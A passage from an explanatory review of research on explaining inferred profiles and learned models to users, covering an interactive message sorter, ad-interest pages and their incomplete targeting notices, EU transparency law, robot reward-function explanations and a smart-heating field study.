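| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness, out of 6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

People with the full version added about 34 words to the word list, removed eight and adjusted bars 18 times. Each of their actions improved the sorter about twice as much as an action in the simpler version, and they reported no more effort than people who used that version.

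The third row of the table qualifies this success. EluciDebug began with only ten words to keep the explanation short, but sorters of this kind often use every word available. When the researchers retrained each person's sorter on all the words in the messages they had filed, the group with no explanations scored higher. This comparison leaves out the word edits and mainly shows that a sorter learns more from 182 examples than from 47. Still, the resulting score of 0.94 was higher than the full version's score under either method. The word controls may have distracted people from the simpler job of filing messages, and three people never filed any.

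The advantage of word editing is speed. Up to 100 actions, the filing group never did better than the word-editing group had done with the same number of actions. Correcting the words is the better choice for someone who will make only ten corrections to a profile, but a user willing to file 200 messages doesn't need to see the words.

The full-version group scored 5.4 points higher on understanding, a large effect of about 1.1 standard deviations. Most of the gap came from questions about words that had no obvious link to a topic but still affected the prediction, on which the full-version group averaged 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. However, only the full-version group could look at a chart of important words during the test. The result shows that they could read such a chart, which matters for a profile page, but not that they came away with a better mental model. They averaged only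 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size, which the screen also explained, and most people in both groups got none of these questions right.

Across all participants, understanding correlated modestly with the sorter's accuracy (0.28). The experiment cannot show that understanding caused the improvement, because the full version added both explanations and new controls.

These results look much better than those from YourNews, where keyword edits were associated with worse recommendations. One likely reason is that users could easily tell a hockey message from a baseball message, so they could see whether a change had helped. The YourNews students were judging relevance to a subject they hardly knew. EluciDebug also showed how strongly each word counted for either folder and let users adjust that weight without deleting the word. Nobody has compared the two designs on the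 same task, so it is unclear how much each difference mattered. Judging recommendations by one's own taste in news or films is probably between the two tasks in difficulty, because people know their own taste better than a stranger does but have no correct answers to check against.

Kulesza and colleagues could make their explanation both sound and nearly complete because the sorter was small. They acknowledged that larger models force a choice between the two. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree gives up soundness, and showing ten of a model's 10,000 features gives up completeness. The problem is worse for a current model of taste with thousands of unnamed weights, so the 2015 result is best read as showing what users can do when the whole model fits on a screen.

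### Errors that users can see but not fix

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner et al., 2020) describes two experiments, one with a poor model and one with a better one, that separately varied whether people saw explanations and whether they could give feedback. With the poor model, people were frustrated when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. The results with the better model suggested that designers should not ask for detailed feedback unless they also explain the model.

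Participants also expected the model to improve, whether or not they had given feedback or seen an explanation. On a profile page with no controls, a user may therefore notice an interest listed by mistake, assume the system will correct it, and find it still there a month later. The experiments measured what people felt and expected, so they don't show how often this happens.

A lack of control can also stop people from reading explanations at all. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Bunt and others in which users who had no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any explanation of it. This suggests that if few people read a profile they can't edit, that is poor evidence that they don't care what it contains.

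### Putting the details on a second screen

The usual compromise between brevity and detail is layered, or progressive, disclosure, which gives users a short statement first and more detail if they ask. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, recommends it for software in general, arguing that beginners learn faster and make fewer errors while experts need only one extra click. But his definition concerns the options in a program, which users have a reason to look for when they need them. Users who don't know that the system has drawn a false conclusion about them have no such reason to ask for more detail.

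In 2022, Mouadh Guesmi and colleagues applied layered explanations to user profiles. Their application, RIMA, inferred a person's interests and explained the resulting profile at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Because they believed different users need different explanations, they studied how people's characteristics related to the level of detail.

The evidence that people like layered explanations is stronger than the evidence that they open the layers. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, tested explanations of hotel recommendations with 170 people. The first layer gave a brief reason, the next showed the balance of positive and negative comments about features such as location, and the last showed the comments themselves. People who could go through all the layers rated the explanations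 and the system more highly than people who could open only one further layer. But the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or had not really interacted with the system. That makes sense for a study of what the layers are like to use, but it makes the result weak evidence of how many customers would open them.

The 2013 music study gives a rough idea of how often users look at explanations. Participants consulted the sheet about the current song during almost every recommendation, but those given the one-feature explanation looked at the general overview an average of only 1.4 times each, over as many as eight songs. They all had the overview on paper, and a researcher asked them after each song why the system had picked it, so people at home would presumably look even less. Kulesza and colleagues suggested starting with the concrete example and letting users move from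 there to the general account, which at least puts first the kind of explanation people already look at.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether presenting detail in layers makes it easier to absorb. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either short or detailed accounts of the data used to train an AI system, with or without progressive disclosure. The detailed accounts took more mental effort, but participants preferred them and reported more trust and better understanding. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the effort, though it made people feel they had learned more.

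This agrees with the 2013 finding that users can want more detail than designers expect, but it is mostly evidence about how users felt. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, warn that detailed accounts may leave people overestimating how much they understand. They asked participants to assess each system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to mark because people drew different, equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also read some parts of the detailed accounts and overlooked others. So if a film profile shows an inferred dislike of action films on its second screen, the designer cannot assume that a user has seen it, even a user who opens that screen and says afterwards that she understood everything.

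## Advertising interest pages and the legal duty to explain

Advertising is probably where the most people have been offered a look at their own profile. Facebook introduced a tool called ad preferences in June 2014. According to Facebook's *Making Ads Better and Giving People More Control* (2014), users could open the tool from any ad, read why they were seeing that ad, and add or remove interests such as electronics. Google has a similar page, now called My Ad Center.

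An ad reaches a user in three steps. The platform infers attributes of each user, such as an interest in photography. An advertiser then chooses which attributes its audience must have, and an auction picks among the advertisers competing to reach that user. The interest page covers the first step and the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice covers the second, so either one can be accurate while the other is misleading.

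### What users can change

Google's *Customize your ads experience* describes lists of topics and brands for which a user can request more or fewer ads. Requesting fewer does not block a topic. In Google's example, a user who has asked for fewer jewellery ads may still get ads for earrings after searching for "earrings". Google offers stronger limits for ads about alcohol, dating, gambling, pregnancy and parenting, and weight loss. It promises to try its best to keep those ads away, but warns that an airline ad might still show a glass of champagne. According to Google's *Control your ad experience*, users can find out who paid for an ad, and can block a single ad for at least six months.

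The "Fewer" option, like a lone "delete" button, does not show why a user chose it. She might choose it for jewellery because the system wrongly inferred that she was interested, or because the inference was right but she has just broken off an engagement. A later search can also outweigh her choice, whereas EluciDebug, the message sorter described earlier, gave a user's change more weight as new evidence came in.

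My Ad Center also shows categories that Google uses to choose ads. Android Central's *How to customize the ads Google shows you in My Ad Center* notes that it shows only the factors a user can customise or disable, and that Google uses others. Separate switches control whether Google may use YouTube history or activity on other sites and apps for advertising. Turning off personalised ads is the most far-reaching option, since Google stated in a help page from September 2024 that it would then delete all the category information.

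Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved towards similar wording. In May 2024, Instagram told users to pick an ad topic and choose to see less of it, and to select "No preference" to undo the choice. The how-to site Online Tech Tips describes the same two options on Facebook. A separate setting lets people restrict Facebook's use of what other companies report about their visits and purchases, but it doesn't let them make corrections.

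Users have almost no way to check whether any of these edits worked. Britain's Gambling Commission warns people who remove an interest on Facebook that advertisers may show similar ads to broad audiences. An unwanted ad may therefore reappear after a successful edit, or disappear after an edit that did nothing because the campaign has ended.

### How many people had seen the list

*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center survey of a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users, conducted in September 2018. Participants logged in, followed instructions to the page listing their ad categories, and answered questions about what they found there. Of all users surveyed, 74% had not known the list existed, although it had been available for about four years.

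| Response | Share of all users |
|---|---|
| Found categories listed | 88% |
| List very accurate | 13% |
| List somewhat accurate | 46% |
| List not very accurate | 22% |
| List not at all accurate | 5% |
| Not very or not at all comfortable with the list | 51% |

In the survey's often-quoted figures, 59% of users found their list accurate and 27% did not, but these shares include users whose page was empty. Among users with a list, about 67% called it accurate and 31% inaccurate. Neither set of figures shows how many entries were wrong, because someone with 25 categories could reasonably call the list "somewhat accurate" even if five were false. Political labels allow a slightly more precise test, since each is a single claim. Facebook had assigned one to 51% of users, and 27% of those users said it described them badly, rising to 36% among self-described moderates.

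Many people were uncomfortable with Facebook making the list even when they found it accurate (48%, compared with 78% of those who found it inaccurate). Better inferences would presumably do little for people who object to an accurate list, and they may want restrictions instead. The ChatGPT users studied by Monteiro and colleagues likewise objected more to advertisers using inferences from their chats than to the chat company using them.

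The survey's 74% may understate how hidden the page was. Pew's instructions for finding it on a computer had six steps, and the researchers excluded respondents who could not log in or find the right page.

### Researchers who bought ads

A user reading an explanation cannot tell what it omits. To find out, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues ran their own Facebook ads for *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They persuaded 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and the explanations that came with them. The researchers then bought ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, aimed them at those people, and compared the explanations with the audience they had requested. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one person with the extension.

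In 79 of the campaigns, the researchers required two or three attributes at once. Every notice named only one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, the notice always named the most common. An ad for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would be explained by video games, the less informative of the two. When the types differed, Facebook seemed to follow a fixed order:

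| Attributes the advertiser required | Attribute in the notice | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and demographic | Demographic | 3 |
| Demographic and behaviour | Demographic | 3 |
| Interest and behaviour | Interest | 3 |
| Interest and uploaded contact list | Interest | 26 |
| Behaviour and uploaded contact list | Contact list | 1 |

A business can upload a contact list, a file of customers' email addresses or phone numbers, to Facebook so that its ads reach those people. Facebook never showed which detail the business had supplied.

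Some notices also suggested reasons that did not exist. In 65 campaigns, the researchers chose no location, yet each notice added that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near the place where the user was. The sentence was not strictly false, because it used the word "may". Andreou and colleagues did not think Facebook meant to mislead users, and suspected that the software filled in the user's current location automatically.

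The sample of 35 people was small and unrepresentative, but a single notice that omits an attribute is enough to prove the main finding that notices can be incomplete. The order of priority is less certain because some rows of the table are based on very few campaigns.

The interest page had different gaps. It listed between 4 and 893 attributes per person, with a median of 153, and 93% of them were interests. About 4% of a person's attributes changed each day, and Facebook kept no history for the user to consult. For each interest there was a short reason, such as having liked a related page, but 97% of these reasons did not identify the page, ad or other activity responsible. Attributes bought from data brokers, companies that compile records on consumers, did not appear at all, although they made up 45% of the ready-made targeting options in the United States. Facebook had said that it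 left them out because it had not collected the data itself. (It announced in March 2018 that it would end this kind of targeting.)

These findings also suggest that participants in the Pew survey may have judged only a small part of their profiles. Pew sent them to a tab called "Your categories", which Andreou and colleagues describe as containing demographic and behavioural information, with interests in another section.

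Quartz's *“Why am I seeing this ad” explanations on Facebook are incomplete* reported that Facebook, responding to the worry that dishonest advertisers could disguise their targeting, pointed to its review of ads before publication. In July 2019 Facebook extended the notice, repairing one of the omissions. According to its *Understand Why You’re Seeing Certain Ads* (2019), users could now see which business had uploaded a list containing their information and which advertisers had used that list in the last 90 days. It is unclear from the companies' help pages whether current notices name every attribute an advertiser required. Finding out would require buying another round of ads, and the 2018 percentages should not be taken to describe Facebook in 2026.

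### Correcting the wrong thing

A notice that names one true reason out of several can lead users to damage their own profiles. Suppose that Facebook has correctly inferred that a woman likes travel, and has wrongly inferred that she recently moved house. She gets an ad for furniture storage and opens the notice, which mentions only travel. She thinks the ad is absurd, so she removes travel. What happens next depends on the rule the advertiser chose, which she can't see:

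| Advertiser's rule | After she removes "travel" |
|---|---|
| Travel and recently moved | This ad stops, but "recently moved" remains for other advertisers to use |
| Travel or recently moved | This ad continues, because "recently moved" still qualifies her |

In both cases she has deleted a true inference and kept the false one. The first case is more deceptive because the ad disappears, which gives her every reason to think she fixed the problem, even though her edit made her profile less accurate.

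(The example is invented. Andreou and colleagues tested "or" rules only on people who had one of the two attributes, so which one Facebook would name for somebody with both is an assumption.)

The YourNews students had a related difficulty, but they could see all the keywords and misjudged their effects. Here the user draws a sensible conclusion from the one reason she was shown. She needs to know what else qualified her for the ad and whether removing one reason would have prevented it. More skill or patience would not give her that information, and neither would clearer wording of the reason she was given.

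An advertiser could exploit the same gap to hide sensitive targeting. If Facebook does name the most common attribute, the advertiser can add a nearly universal attribute of the same type as the sensitive one, and the notice will show that instead. Andreou and colleagues give the example of accessing Facebook from a mobile device, an attribute with an audience of two billion.

### What people wanted to be told

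For *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* (2018), Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues interviewed 32 people from the San Francisco area while they looked at ads on their own devices. Only five had known that ads came with explanations, and none had seen Facebook's page of inferred interests.

Explanations that mentioned unspecified browsing activity confused 20 participants, and 22 preferred specific explanations that mentioned, for example, a website they had visited, their age range and their location. Four people found it creepy when an explanation named the exact products they had looked at, but seven found the vague explanations creepy, partly because the wording let them imagine that advertisers were reading their email.

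Participants then used Facebook's advertising tools to target people like themselves, and wrote the explanation they would want that audience to see. Some deliberately left out attributes they had just selected. One man targeted young renters within a certain income range who were interested in music. He mentioned only youth and music in his explanation, because he didn't want an advertiser to repeat the rest back to him.

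User approval is a poor guide to whether an explanation is complete. Participants in Eslami and colleagues' study were satisfied with an explanation that cited an interest in personal finance, an age range and a location, and said they needed no further detail. Andreou and colleagues found that notices in much the same form left out attributes. Eslami and colleagues acknowledge that a study of users' reactions can't establish whether an explanation reveals all the information behind an ad. A layered notice could perhaps satisfy users and also be complete, with a tactful reason first and the full list for anyone who wants to make a correction.

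The interviews also show why a false inference may go uncorrected even when the user reads it. Twenty-three of the 32 participants tried to justify interests they did not recognise. A man listed as interested in Minneapolis supposed it was because he liked the musician Prince, who came from there. Seven participants blamed themselves for giving Facebook too little or the wrong information. A flattering explanation could also make a label easier to accept. A 30-year-old woman whom Facebook had labelled a baby boomer decided that she must seem mature and business-minded.

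As they saw more errors, 26 participants concluded that the algorithm was less capable than they had believed. One realized that "kayaking" was on his list because he used Kayak, a travel app. People may need to see several obvious mistakes before they trust their own judgment over the system's, so a page that shows only the system's most confident inferences could make users less willing to challenge the wrong ones. This is a guess, because the study lasted one session and did not measure corrections.

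### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights over data about themselves. The Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms, meaning services such as Facebook and YouTube that publish material supplied by their users. Most of these rules apply to ordinary ads and recommendations, but the strongest right to an explanation does not:

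| Provision | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 12 | Whenever a company owes a person information under the GDPR's transparency and access rules | A concise, intelligible answer in plain language |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences |
| GDPR Article 16 | Inaccurate or incomplete personal data of any kind | Correction or completion |
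| Digital Services Act Article 26 | Every ad on an online platform | The main parameters used to choose the recipient, and how to change them where possible |
| Digital Services Act Article 27 | Recommender systems on online platforms | The main parameters, and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions |

Article 15 also gives people a general right to a copy of their personal data, whatever the company uses it for. Point (h) covers the reasoning behind decisions under Article 22, which are those that software makes alone and that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The words "at least in those cases" leave room to argue for a wider duty, but a company showing someone a film or a shoe ad will usually say that it has made no such decision. European data protection authorities said in guidelines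 they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that targeted advertising would not typically have a significant effect, but that it could, for example if a company used knowledge of a person's money troubles to keep showing her ads for high-interest loans.

The leading case on what counts as an adequate explanation is C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which supplied the assessment, did not satisfactorily explain to the customer how it had reached the result, and the dispute went through several Austrian authorities and courts.

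The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, which amounts to requiring a faithful explanation. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed if their data had been different. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

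For the storage ad, such an explanation would read "You would not have seen this ad if we had not thought that you recently moved." Under the "and" rule, this would lead the user to the false inference. It would be untrue under the "or" rule, where changing either attribute alone makes no difference, so the explanation would have to cover both together. The judgment doesn't oblige Facebook to provide such an explanation for an ordinary ad, but its reasoning is the best available legal description of one that a lay user could act on.

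Article 16 seems to give users a right to correct false inferences, and under the 2018 guidelines it covers both the profile a company produces and the data used to produce it. The right is harder to apply to taste, because "recently moved" is either true or false, but "likely to be interested in travel" is a prediction, which the company can defend as reasonable. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's exam script, the Court said that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which it was collected. A person who wants the profiling to stop has a clearer route in Article 21, which lets anyone object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The company must then stop, whether or not its inferences were right.

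Article 26 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice. It also bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data such as religion, health or sexual orientation. Users must be able to reach the notice's information directly from the ad, and learn who placed the ad and who paid for it. But the article requires only "meaningful information" about the "main parameters", so a platform could try to defend a notice that omits the less important ones. It is doubtful that naming one attribute out of three would comply, especially if the platform picks the most common attribute instead of the most informative.

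Article 27 requires less individual detail. A platform must state which criteria matter most to its recommendations and why, but it can do so in one general document for all users. It doesn't have to tell a user that her feed reflects an inferred love of football. If the platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one that does not use profiling. Small companies are mostly exempt from Articles 26 and 27, and a streaming service that shows only films it has licensed is generally not an online platform.

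In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would let companies refuse or charge for an access request if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect research of the kind described here, because researchers who want to know what a platform has inferred often ask volunteers to request their own files. Another amendment would rewrite Article 22 to make clearer when companies may rely on automated decisions.

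## Robots and home devices that say what they have learned

Facebook and Google users have almost no way to tell whether editing an ad interest helped. Robotics researchers can measure whether a correction helped, because they can decide in advance what a robot should learn and then score its behavior. Typically, the robot has learned a reward function from a person's demonstrations or choices between alternatives, and the person has to find out what it got wrong.

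Suppose she is teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. She takes hold of the arm and moves it through the task several times, keeping the mug upright, close to the table and away from a colleague. With so much to watch, she forgets about an open laptop, and the mug sometimes passes far from it and sometimes right beside it. The software finds no consistent pattern in the distance to the laptop, so it gives that distance a weight of zero. The robot then compares two routes (the numbers are invented, and higher is better):

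| Feature | Learned weight | Short route | Wide route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug upright | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Close to the table | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Away from the colleague | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Away from the laptop | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total with the learned weights | | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Total if the laptop counted equally | | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The robot takes the short route, although its teacher would want the wide one.

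### Lists, demonstrations and contrasts

A list of the four weights would show the mistake at once. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, call this a feature-space explanation. They warn that people may struggle with a long list, or understand every weight and still be unable to predict what the robot will do. Designers can shorten the list to the most important features, but here that would leave out the laptop, because a feature with no weight is dropped first.

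The robot can also show what it has learned by carrying the mug while she watches. Sanneman and Shah call this a policy-space explanation. It works even when the features have no readable names. But if the arm passes close to the laptop, she has to guess whether the robot ignores laptops, prefers short routes or was avoiding her colleague.

Some displays combine the two approaches by breaking down the reward that the robot expects from each action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* showed this breakdown as bars to 124 non-experts watching a program play a simple strategy game. The bars significantly improved people's mental models only when combined with saliency maps, which highlight what the program is attending to.

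A third method contrasts two behaviours and gives the reward for each. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that earns 4 points for driving straight and would have earned 2 for swerving. A user could guess from this that the reward function penalises swerving. The paper's software searched for informative contrasts using six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity between the two behaviours and brevity.

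Wehner and colleagues left testing with human users to future work. They tested the contrasts on a neural network instead of a person. The network learned from 800 contrasts, then predicted the rewards for new behaviour in a simulated burning building. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most. A network can also compare dozens of features at once, which people can't, so the result is weak evidence of which contrasts would help a person.

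Contrasts with a large difference in reward helped the network most, but searching for them could miss the robot's mistake with the laptop. The robot gives no weight to distance from the laptop, so two routes that differ only in that distance get the same score. A user who saw the equal scores would know what was wrong, but the search would tend to skip that pair.

### Testing whether someone understands a reward function

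Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of understanding. Suppose the teacher wrongly believes that the robot cares about the mug, the colleague and the laptop, when it really cares about the mug, the colleague and the height above the table:

| Test | What she does | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes in her own words what the robot considers | 2 of the 4 features that she or the robot uses are common to both, so 0.5 |
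| Feature selection | Picks the relevant features from a list and weights them | Also 0.5, if she picks the same three |
| Preference | Says which route the robot would rate higher | Wrong, because she picks the wide route |
| Best demonstration | Shows the route she thinks the robot would rate highest | 2.3 out of a possible 2.4, or 0.96 |

(The first two tests also score how she ranks the features by importance, which the example leaves out.) She gets nearly full marks on the last test despite her wrong belief, because the wide route happens to do well on everything the robot does care about. A researcher who used only that test would conclude that she understood the robot.

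The 2021 paper described a planned experiment. Sanneman and Shah expected lists of features to work better in simple settings and demonstrations to work better in complex ones. They also expected a second task to reduce people's understanding without changing which kind of explanation worked better. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broad range of techniques in 2022. According to Wehner and colleagues, this work also looked at mental workload and covered only linear reward functions, in which the total is a weighted sum, as in the table of routes.

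All of these explanations present the learned weights as settled. But a weight of zero could mean either that the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or that she forgot about it, and only she knows which.

### A robot that names what it is unsure about

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with this by giving each feature a second number, β, for how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. The probability that she demonstrates a particular route is then proportional to

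exp(β₁w₁x₁ + β₂w₂x₂ + …),

where w is how much she cares about a feature and x is the route's value for it. Only the product of β and w affects her behaviour. If she cares about the laptop but pays it no attention (w = 1, β = 0), her demonstrations look the same as if she paid attention but did not care (w = 0, β = 1). More demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

The robot can at least work out which features to ask about. A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork. The software then checks how much each remaining feature varies across the person's demonstrations, because a feature she is controlling should have a similar value in all of them. If she is controlling the mug's tilt but not its distance to the laptop, the tilt will vary little and the distance a lot. To judge whether a feature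 varies little enough, the software compares it with simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore that feature.

The researchers tested three ways of asking for new demonstrations on 12 people with moderate experience of robots. Each participant guided a real robot arm by hand under all three conditions, in varying order. In the first, the robot just asked to be shown how to move the mug. In the second, called a rollout, it first carried the mug the way it had learned. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked the participant to focus on it. An experimenter read out the prompts. Participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had not learned about the laptop and three for one that had not learned about the nearby person.

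To measure improvement, the researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed set of flawed ones, refitted the reward function, and calculated the true quality of the routes it scored highest. A change of 0.01 is 1% of the difference in quality between the best and worst available routes.

| Result | Plain request | Rollout | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward, all demonstrations treated alike | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.017 |
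| Change in reward, software told which feature the person was focusing on | not applicable | not applicable | +0.021 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The results supported the main hypothesis that naming the feature would produce a better reward function. The gain was small but statistically clear, while the other two methods made the robot slightly worse.

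But the first row of the table shows that the new demonstrations were no better for the robot when the software treated them like any others. A likely reason is that people who focused on the laptop became less careful about the rest. In the test involving the nearby person, for example, participants varied about three times as much in how far they kept from the laptop. Software without information about what they were focusing on could infer from this that they cared less about the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore had it use the new demonstrations for the named feature and the old ones for everything else.

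The sentence therefore helped mainly by making clear to both sides what the correction was about. An ad platform has no such information when a user asks for fewer jewellery ads. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only after the robot has named the feature, because otherwise there is no way to know what the person was attending to. Participants' reports support this. After a rollout they often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn, but after hearing the sentence nearly all said they had emphasised the right one.

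The results did not support the other two hypotheses, that the sentence would reduce workload and that people would prefer it. Participants moved the same heavy arm through the same task in all conditions and reported similar effort. Those who liked the rollout best said it gave them something concrete to repair, and one described making the smallest possible change to an existing route. A participant who preferred the plain request said that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to explain it.

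The sentence was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than in the other conditions, while others moved as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, similar to the rollout that five participants preferred.

### Asking better questions

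A second study by the same researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the physical demonstrations with questions. The robot showed two routes side by side and asked which one the person preferred. Answering is less work than guiding an arm, but only if the software picks useful pairs.

The usual method starts from what the software learned from the demonstrations and asks about the pair whose answer would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. If the software has wrongly learned that the laptop doesn't matter, it uses its first questions to correct that mistake. Merker and colleagues instead have the software keep what it learned about well-taught features, discard what it learned about neglected ones, and assume that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It is then most uncertain about the laptop, so it picks routes that pass at different distances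 from it. In simulations, this improved the robot's score by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with the usual method.

The researchers then tested the new questions and the explanatory sentence separately and together on 12 people. Each person answered ten questions for each of two flawed robots in all four conditions. They watched simulated routes on a screen because letting a real robot arm follow bad ones would have been unsafe.

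| Questions | Sentence naming the feature | Workload, 0 to 100 | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Better chosen | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Usual | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Better chosen | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Better questions improved the reward function by 1.4 standard deviations, and the sentence improved it by 1.6. Together they improved it by 5.8, more than the sum of the two. The effects were probably this large partly because everyone had the same goals and began with identical robots.

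The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, as the researchers had predicted, and it reduced workload. Contrary to two other predictions, people did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly, although both versions with the sentence ranked higher. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference.

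Some participants disliked being told to consider one feature at a time. One was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another liked balancing them. The simulations showed a related problem. After giving the sentence, the software treats the person's answers as if she considered only the named feature, so it cannot learn from them how to trade off the laptop against the colleague. When there was just one feature the robot had failed to learn, its performance peaked after a few questions with the sentence and then declined. The researchers suggest broadening the person's focus as the robot learns, but they have not tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

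The October study also did not repeat the May study's check of how much the sentence contributed by itself. The software again interpreted people's answers differently after giving the sentence, so the improvement could have come from better answers, the software's better use of them, or both.

### Scoring people against an assigned preference

In both studies, Merker and colleagues gave every participant the same four goals before each condition: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop, and avoid the person. Because the researchers knew the true reward function, they could calculate exactly how much each set of corrections improved the robot. If participants had used their own preferences, the researchers would have had to estimate the robot's accuracy from later choices it hadn't learned from.

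The drawback is that participants couldn't say the laptop didn't matter. Asking about a neglected feature is meant to distinguish people who forgot about it from people who don't care, but the study included only people who forgot. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters and then request demonstrations. This would be useful in a home robot, though asking about the laptop could make someone think she ought to care about it.

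An assigned preference can also make a reasonable answer look wrong. The reward function in the May study always scored a route higher if it stayed farther from the laptop. Participants who demonstrated a safe working distance therefore scored lower, even though many people probably want the mug just far enough from a laptop and no farther, a preference that a single weight on distance can't express.

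The language model removes whatever a typical person would not consider necessary, so it could drop an unusual preference before the user is asked about it. Someone who wants the mug kept away from a treasured bowl, for example, would then have to notice the problem from the robot's behaviour, as after a rollout.

The participants also never had to catch a false explanation, because the named feature was always the right one. In the October simulations, the software sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded what it had correctly learned about that feature and performed worse until it had enough answers to relearn it. Neither study shows whether a person would notice such a mistake and tell the robot that it already understood the laptop.

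### A heating system that learned from its owners

McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, gave people a system that learned preferences of their own. They installed Squid, a smart heating system that combined a radiator valve with a web application, in ten English homes for seven weeks in early 2023. It learned how warm the 18 participants wanted a room to be at different energy prices. Whenever someone moved the temperature slider, Squid recorded the chosen temperature and the current price, then adjusted a straight line relating the two:

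target temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free − price sensitivity × price.

Every household started with a preferred temperature of 22°C and a sensitivity of 0.245 degrees per penny. At 12p per unit of energy, Squid would set the target to about 19°C, and at the maximum price of 35p, to about 13.5°C. It kept separate price-temperature lines, called profiles, for nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends.

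A profiles page showed the line as a chart, the preferred temperature as a number, and price sensitivity on a gauge. Users could reset a profile there or correct it gradually with the slider. Most seemed satisfied that the page described what Squid had learned about them, and McAreavey and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had a wrong mental model of the learning feature. In an earlier study of a similar thermostat, several users had overlooked the price and thought the thermostat learned their preferences by time of day.

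A participant called Isaad found nothing on the page to act on. He said that the chart gave him no action to take and that the gauge meant little without a target. The page had reset buttons but didn't explain when a user might want them. Another participant, Naadir, mostly overlooked the menu for switching between profiles, so he focused on the active profile and could easily have missed an error in another. Isaad suggested showing the profiles side by side, which would probably have solved Naadir's problem too.

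Two participants asked how Squid could know what temperature they would want if energy were free, when it never had been. One of them, Simone, said she always picked 19°C, but the page gave her a figure of twenty-something. If someone always chose 19°C when the price was about 12p, their choices would almost perfectly match the line Squid started with, and Squid would keep reporting a preference for 22°C. That number would come from the designers' starting assumption, and nothing on the page showed this.

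Squid had no controls for addressing other objections. A participant called Ender saw low price sensitivity on one profile and protested that he was always checking for offers and promotions. Both he and Squid may have been right, because he could be careful about prices when shopping but not when heating his home, but the gauge presented a narrow measurement as a character trait. Naadir and his partner Wiola disagreed with the use of a straight line. Naadir thought the temperature should follow a curve or stop falling at some minimum. They could move or reset the line, but couldn't tell Squid that it was the wrong shape.

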